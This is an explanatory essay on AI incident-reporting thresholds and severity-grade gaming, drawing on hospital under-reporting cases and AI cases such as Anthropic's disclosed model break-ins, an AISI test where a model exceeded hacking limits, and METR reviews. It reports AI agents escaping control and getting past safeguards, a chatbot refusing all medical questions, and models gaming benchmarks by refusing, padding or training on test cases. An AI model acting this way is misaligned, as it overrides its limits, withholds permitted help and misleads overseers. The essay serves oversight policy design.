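A lower reporting threshold catches more warning signs but also produces more reports that aren't useful. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people already have to check large numbers of automated alerts about AI systems. Suppose a monitor reviews a million agent sessions a day, ten of which involve a real attempt to escape. If it catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions, it produces nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A law that required a report for every alert would overwhelm the regulator with false reports.

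If developers had to report only confirmed escapes, there would be far fewer reports, and someone could read each one properly. But developers would decide what counts as confirmed, and they have reasons to set that bar high. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting mainly because developers are often the only ones who can see a hazard early.

The right threshold also depends on what response a report triggers. Suppose a short notice costs €1,000 to write and read, a full investigation costs €100,000, and preventing one serious incident saves €1 million. Notices are then worth their cost if at least one in 1,000 prevents a serious incident, and investigations if at least one in ten does. These figures are invented, but a notice will nearly always be much cheaper than an investigation, so it makes sense to require notices for many more events.

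England's old framework used the same threshold for reporting and investigation. An AI regulator could instead ask for a brief notice of every confirmed loss of control and then choose which cases to investigate. In the wiki case, a one-page notice describing what the agents did and how the company stopped them might have been enough.

Near misses that a safeguard stops, such as a blocked attempt to delete data, are probably too common to report individually. Developers could instead report monthly totals by cause, with a few detailed examples. Totals would show whether a known problem was growing, but they would be less useful for spotting a new one, because the first example of an unfamiliar failure might be a single case in a category marked "other". A rule could require a separate notice when an agent gets past a safeguard in a way the developer hasn't seen before, even if a second safeguard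 stops it.

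## How are severity grades gamed, and what limits it?

When a severe grade leads to an investigation, a fine or bad press, people have a reason to avoid giving it. An organisation games its severity figures when it changes how it records, grades or produces failures so that the figures improve but safety doesn't. Each of the four main ways to do this can look like an honest mistake.

| Route | Example | Innocent explanation | Evidence of gaming |
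|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting | A nurse tells nobody about a wrong dose | The nurse didn't know it counted as an incident | Staff normally report this kind of event, but not when it would count against them |
| Grading down | A manager calls permanent harm "moderate" | Careful graders often disagree | Independent graders nearly always choose a higher grade, mostly near the threshold |
| Redefining the category | A company stops counting failures during tests | The old definition was unworkable | The total falls under the new definition but not under the old one |
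| Changing behaviour to suit the measure | A chatbot refuses all medical questions | Refusing is sometimes right | Measured harm falls while other harm rises |

Grading down is the hardest form of gaming to tell from honest disagreement, which is common even among trained graders. Suppose independent graders check a random sample of a hospital's reports and disagree with 30 of its grades. If both sides apply the same standard, the independent graders should choose the higher grade in about half of those disagreements. If they chose the higher grade 24 times and the lower grade 6 times, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about once in 700 such samples.

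That still wouldn't prove gaming, because the outside graders might simply be harsher. In the study of English prisons, the GPs often saw harm where the study team didn't, though neither group had a reason to hide it. A better test is whether the gap is wider for cases near the threshold, or whether it grew after a penalty began.

### Harm that never gets reported

Researchers can find unreported harm by comparing patients' records with incident reports. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) did this for 795 patients at three American hospitals, in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. Of the 393 adverse events they found, a structured review of the records caught 354 and an automated search of billing data caught 35, but staff had voluntarily reported only four.

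Much of this underreporting is probably not deliberate. The US health department's inspector general, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012), estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Hospital administrators said that staff hadn't thought about six in ten of the harmful events were reportable, which clearer definitions might fix. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Any concealment is more likely to be in this group, as are events that staff were too busy to report.

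Under-reporting makes a high count ambiguous. Suppose hospital A makes 500 errors a year and reports 60% of them, while hospital B makes 1,000 and reports 10%. A reports 300 errors and B reports 100, so the safer hospital looks three times worse. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have better staff survey results on safety culture and better ratings for managing risk, but it found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. A high reporting rate is therefore a sign that staff feel able to speak up, but it doesn't prove that patients are safer.

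The mix of grades can help detect underreporting. Staff can leave out a harmless error more easily than a death, so if a hospital has few reports and most are severe, its staff may be reporting only what they can't avoid reporting.

### Downgraded incidents at Shrewsbury and Telford

A well-documented case of grading down comes from maternity care at Shrewsbury and Telford, an English hospital trust. The *Ockenden Report* (Ockenden, 2022) describes an independent review of 1,592 incidents involving 1,486 families, most of whom were patients between 2000 and 2019.

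The trust often held a "High Risk Case Review", its own less rigorous procedure, instead of declaring a serious incident under the national rules. It didn't report these reviews to NHS England, its commissioners or even its own board. Between 2011 and 2019 it used them for some maternal deaths, stillbirths, newborn deaths and brain injuries that met the criteria for a full investigation.

In one case from 2015, a baby suffered skull fractures and a brain injury after staff used three instruments in turn and pulled ten times. In a transcript of the meeting that chose the lesser review, someone explains that a serious incident "gets reported all over the patch". Another person there had insisted on recording the meeting because of how colleagues had run earlier investigations.

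A member of staff gave Ockenden's team a more innocent account. The local commissioner had once criticised the trust for declaring too many serious incidents. Staff looked again, decided that some hadn't met the criteria, and created the new reviews for cases that still deserved attention. If that is right, the pressure to downgrade came partly from the commissioner, which treated a high count as a bad sign. In 2014, however, the care regulator told the trust that it was reporting too few.

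The innocent account can't explain everything. By 2010 the trust had a written list of events it had to investigate as serious incidents, including maternal deaths and certain newborn deaths, so classifying many of these cases required little judgement. Staff also often decided early that nothing had gone wrong with the care, which removed the need for the investigation that could have tested that decision.

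Ockenden's chapter on governance states that the trust downgraded incidents "apparently to avoid external scrutiny". Patient Safety Learning (2022), a charity, quotes a firmer passage from the report without "apparently". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the transcript shows a motive at one meeting, but the grades alone don't show why the trust downgraded the other incidents.

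### Payment penalties and billing codes

In October 2008 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain complications acquired in hospital, including urinary infections from catheters. Hospitals record complications as billing codes, so they could avoid the penalty by preventing infections or by coding them differently.

*Effect of Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired, Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection* (Meddings, Reichert and colleagues, 2012) examined bills from 96 hospitals in Michigan. In 2009 the nonpayment policy reduced payment for 25 of 781,343 hospital stays. Hospitals coded only 2.6% of hospital-acquired urinary infections as catheter-related, although catheters cause most of them.

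Gaming in response to the penalty can't be the main reason billing codes miss most catheter infections, because they already missed most of them before the penalty began. Hospitals coded a catheter infection in 0.09% of stays in 2007, before the penalty, and in 0.14% in 2009. One likely reason for the missing codes is that coders rely on doctors to write down that a catheter caused the infection, and doctors often don't.

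National data give more reason to suspect gaming. *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy on Billing Rates* (Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues, 2015) found that billing for two of the targeted infections dropped abruptly when the policy began. Kawai and colleagues cautioned that the drop might reflect changes in coding. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Grace Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) instead used infections that 398 hospitals had counted for surveillance under standard definitions, and found no evidence that the policy had reduced infection rates. The two studies used different sets of hospitals, but gaming would produce this pattern, in which billed infections fall without a matching fall in counted ones.

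Hospitals could also test every patient's urine on arrival, so that they can record more infections as "present on admission" and avoid the penalty. Some patients would then get antibiotics they don't need, and the penalty doesn't measure that harm.

### Developers that grade their own failures

Ockenden's team could read the trust's patient records, but an AI developer's logs usually stay inside the company. The developer searches for its own failures, decides how bad they were and chooses what to publish.

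Even a developer willing to disclose incidents can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The company found a fourth only while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It reports no other case of "similar or worse severity".

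Publishing the missed incident makes an attempt to hide it unlikely. But Anthropic decided what counted as similar severity and used its own model to do the grading, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

An outside tester can reduce that dependence. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report on the same behaviour, so readers can compare the two.

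A developer can also make a failure sound less alarming by describing its cause differently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. Anthropic's chief executive agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The test was in fact misconfigured, because the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access while the test was connected to the internet. This explains how the models reached the internet but not why they behaved as they did once they had access, so a record of the incident needs to cover both.

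### METR checks Anthropic's grade

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic graded the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The company had raised this grade from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company trying to game its grades would be unlikely to do that, although "low" is still reassuring.

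METR then reviewed the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

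METR and Anthropic gave the same grade for different reasons. If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the grade could be out of date by the next model. A hospital has the same problem when it records "no harm" both for a patient whom staff examined and for one whom nobody checked. Recording the strength of the evidence beside the grade would separate these cases.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. But METR saw examples missing from the public version that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version might therefore have given a more favourable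 grade.

METR had much more access when it later reviewed a different risk, that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement could matter in practice, because the threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

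In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. That is better than silent editing, but other experts can't check how METR weighed the redacted evidence.

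A more basic difficulty, raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. "The risk is low" has no agreed test, unlike "the patient stayed in hospital longer". An auditor can check a grade properly only if the developer has stated in advance what evidence would change it.

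### Better scores without safer answers

A model can also improve its severity score without becoming safer. If a test counts only harmful recommendations, the model can score well by refusing to answer, as the "do nothing" strategy showed. It can do well on a test that counts only omissions by listing as many treatments as it can. Hedging is a milder version of both. An answer such as "Some doctors would start the drug and others would stop it" mentions the right action but does not help the patient.

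The NOHARM benchmark guards against this by penalizing answers both for leaving out appropriate actions and for including inappropriate ones. Suppose the appropriate actions in a case have a total weight of 34, and so do the inappropriate ones. A refusal has a recall of 0 and scores 0. An answer that lists every action has a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%, so it scores 0.67. An answer that includes only the two most important appropriate actions, with weights of 24 and 8, scores 0.97.

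Some padding could still go unpenalized, because *First, do NOHARM* calculates precision only from recommendations that match an action on its prepared list. Useless advice that isn't on the list doesn't lower precision. To check whether long answers had an unfair advantage, the researchers reduced the recall of answers longer than the longest expert-based reference. The models' ranking hardly changed (the correlation was above 0.99), so length didn't drive it. But the prompt for this check asked for about 200 words, which left little room for padding, so the check doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to pad its answers.

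Vague answers are less of a problem, because the automatic grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it to spell out routine advice, such as when to come back, without improving its judgement on hard decisions. Leaving whole categories of action, including counselling and referrals, out of the scoring didn't change the overall rankings much, so this doesn't seem to explain the current results.

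Developers can also train a model on the test itself. The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave one model the public cases with the experts' recommendations and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the real systems showed this pattern, and scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95.

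This is good evidence that the tested models hadn't memorised the public answers, but weaker evidence against subtler tuning. A model would improve on both sets whether it had learned what the graders generally reward or had gained better medical judgement. Testing whether patients or doctors make better decisions with the model could help distinguish the two.

### Safeguards and their weak points

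An organisation can detect grading down by comparing its grades with those from blind re-grading, in which outside graders assess a random sample of its cases without seeing the original grades. Graders of potential harm shouldn't see the outcome either, because knowing it can bias their judgement. A small sample can still miss rare abuse. The graders also depend on the organisation's own records, and Shrewsbury's internal reviews often failed to establish why an incident had happened.

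Separating reporting from punishment makes people less afraid to report. Wei and Heim note that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft get reported, compared with 14% for harm in American hospitals. The comparison is rough, but one explanation is that pilots rarely get blamed for hitting a bird. However, a regulator that never penalises anyone gives a careless company little reason to improve. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for learning and for accountability.

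Near misses are the best candidates for protected reports, because nobody needs compensation and the reporter could easily have stayed silent. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. But a promise of protection works only if people believe it. Ockenden's team promised staff anonymity, yet several withdrew their evidence shortly before publication, mainly because they feared being identified. Protecting an employee also doesn't give the employer a reason to pass the report on. A company might use a protected channel to gain immunity for a failure it would have had to disclose anyway.

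Triggers that need no judgement leave less room to dispute the grade. It is much harder to dispute whether a mother died than whether her care was poor. Shrewsbury shows that staff can ignore a list of such triggers if nobody outside the hospital checks it. For deaths, an overseer could compare the hospital's reports with official death records. AI incidents have no equivalent register, though the owner of a hacked system may notice the break-in and report it separately. For this reason, Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several groups. In the aviation data, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the wildlife reports and added details to another 7%.

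Audits are the strongest check on failures that nobody reported, as the hospital record reviews show. Preparing for an audit can also uncover incidents, since Anthropic found its fourth while preparing material for METR. But an auditor who sees only the company's summary can test the reasoning in it and can't find incidents it leaves out. An auditor who relies on the company for access or future work may also hesitate to criticise it. A right to choose which logs to inspect, and to publish without the company's approval, would reduce both problems.

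Publishing changes to grades and definitions makes redefinition easier to spot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on its updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR published the original and updated versions of a review from May 2026, with an appendix on the differences. A list of changes shows that a definition changed, but not whether the change was justified or which models it affected. A developer could find out which models were affected by grading the same models under the old and new definitions for a year.
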